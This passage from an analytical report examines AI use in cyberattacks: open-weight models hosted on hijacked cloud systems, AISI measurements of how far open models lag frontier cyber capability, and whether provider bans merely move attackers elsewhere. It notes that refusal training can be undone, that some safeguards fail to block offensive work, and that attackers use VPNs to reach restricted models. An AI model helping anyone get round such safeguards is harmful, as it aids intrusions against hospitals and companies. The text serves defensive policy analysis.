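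Providers can offer spending limits on every key, including keys for free credits, and watch for sudden changes in how a customer uses a model. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* notes that some providers already log affected users out and remove their stored payment cards when they detect abuse. This stops the charges but may interrupt a business whose products depend on the model, so a false alarm is harmful here too.

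### Models that nobody can withdraw

Users can run an open-weight model on any computer with enough power, so the developer has no way to inspect their requests or cut off their access. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but users can often undo that training because they have the model's parameters. If someone later finds a dangerous use, the developer can't recall copies that users have already downloaded.

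Google has found attackers who already work this way. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group, UNC6508, installed an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had broken into. The group used its victims' computing power, and no AI company could see the requests. Its targets included American medical facilities, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. In April, Mandiant also found an attacker who had hijacked cloud environments and was renting powerful processors for AI work at the victim's expense.

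Hosting a model on a victim's system leaves traces, such as an unexplained bill for AI processors, which would give a hospital reason to investigate. But as Ticong notes, research organisations already use so much computing that they may overlook it, much as METR did. If a group bought its own hardware, nobody else would receive such a bill.

### Four to seven months behind

How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 self-contained security tasks and ten runs at The Last Ones, its simulated company network. It then matched each downloadable model to the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their releases.

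| Open-weight model | Closest match on single tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. That range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On The Last Ones, its model did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier that was not itself among the best, so its lag there was longer than seven months. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence, because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or of general planning ability. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did little to get the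 best out of them.

A shorter lag in months need not mean a smaller gap in ability, because the leading models were also improving faster. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every *T* months, a lag of *L* months puts the leaders ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*). With AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months for *T*, the old lag of 6 to 10 months gives a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. With its later estimate of 4.7 months, the new lag gives 1.8 to 2.8. This calculation is rough because AISI both revised its estimate of the pace and observed new models, but it gives no reason to think the gap in ability had closed.

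Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 widened the lead over open models again in April, and AISI did not predict whether open models would match that jump as quickly as earlier ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, released in July, was still significantly below the newest leading models. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that its safeguards did not block offensive work. By August, however, GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so the time lag between leading and open models did not grow on that one benchmark.

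### Do limits only move attackers elsewhere?

Critics of provider limits can argue that a banned attacker will switch to another model, and there is evidence for this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. The exploit_agent system that Google found was connected to several models. OpenAI also reports that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models that run locally.

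A ban can reduce harm even if every banned attacker switches to another model. The reduction depends on how much less the attacker can do with the best substitute and how long the switch takes. Suppose an intruder breaks into ten companies a month with a leading model and would manage seven with a downloadable one, but needs half a month to set it up. In the first month after the ban, the intruder breaks into 3.5 companies instead of ten. After that, the ban prevents three break-ins a month, so crediting it with preventing all ten would overstate its effect.

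Attackers' behaviour suggests that the substitutes are worse, at least for some purposes. GTG-50020 attacked thirty companies to get a better model, even though capable ones were free to download. Buyers pay rising prices for stolen accounts. The two Chinese propaganda operations in OpenAI's June report used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, although OpenAI could not determine why they preferred it to a Chinese model. This evidence is biased, however, because providers see the attackers who still want their models and almost never see those who are content with a local one.

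Attackers are limited more by what the models can do than by price. AISI estimated that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make 71 with DeepSeek, but the extra runs would help only if the cheaper model had some chance of success. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled.

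The four-month delay gives defenders ample time to install an update, but it is too short for slower repairs, such as fixing the weak passwords and excessive permissions in Verizon's data on suppliers. Half of those problems remained after almost eight months, and by then a downloadable model may have caught up with the one that prompted the warning.

Downloadable models have already caught up on older abilities. In June, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's single tasks, and RAND showed that Opus 4.6, working as an agent, could solve all the challenges that had defeated most novices. Refusing that level of help may still stop a beginner who doesn't know how to run a model locally, but a capable group can download a similar model. Restrictions on models such as GPT-6.2 Astra protect more, as long as no comparable model can be downloaded.
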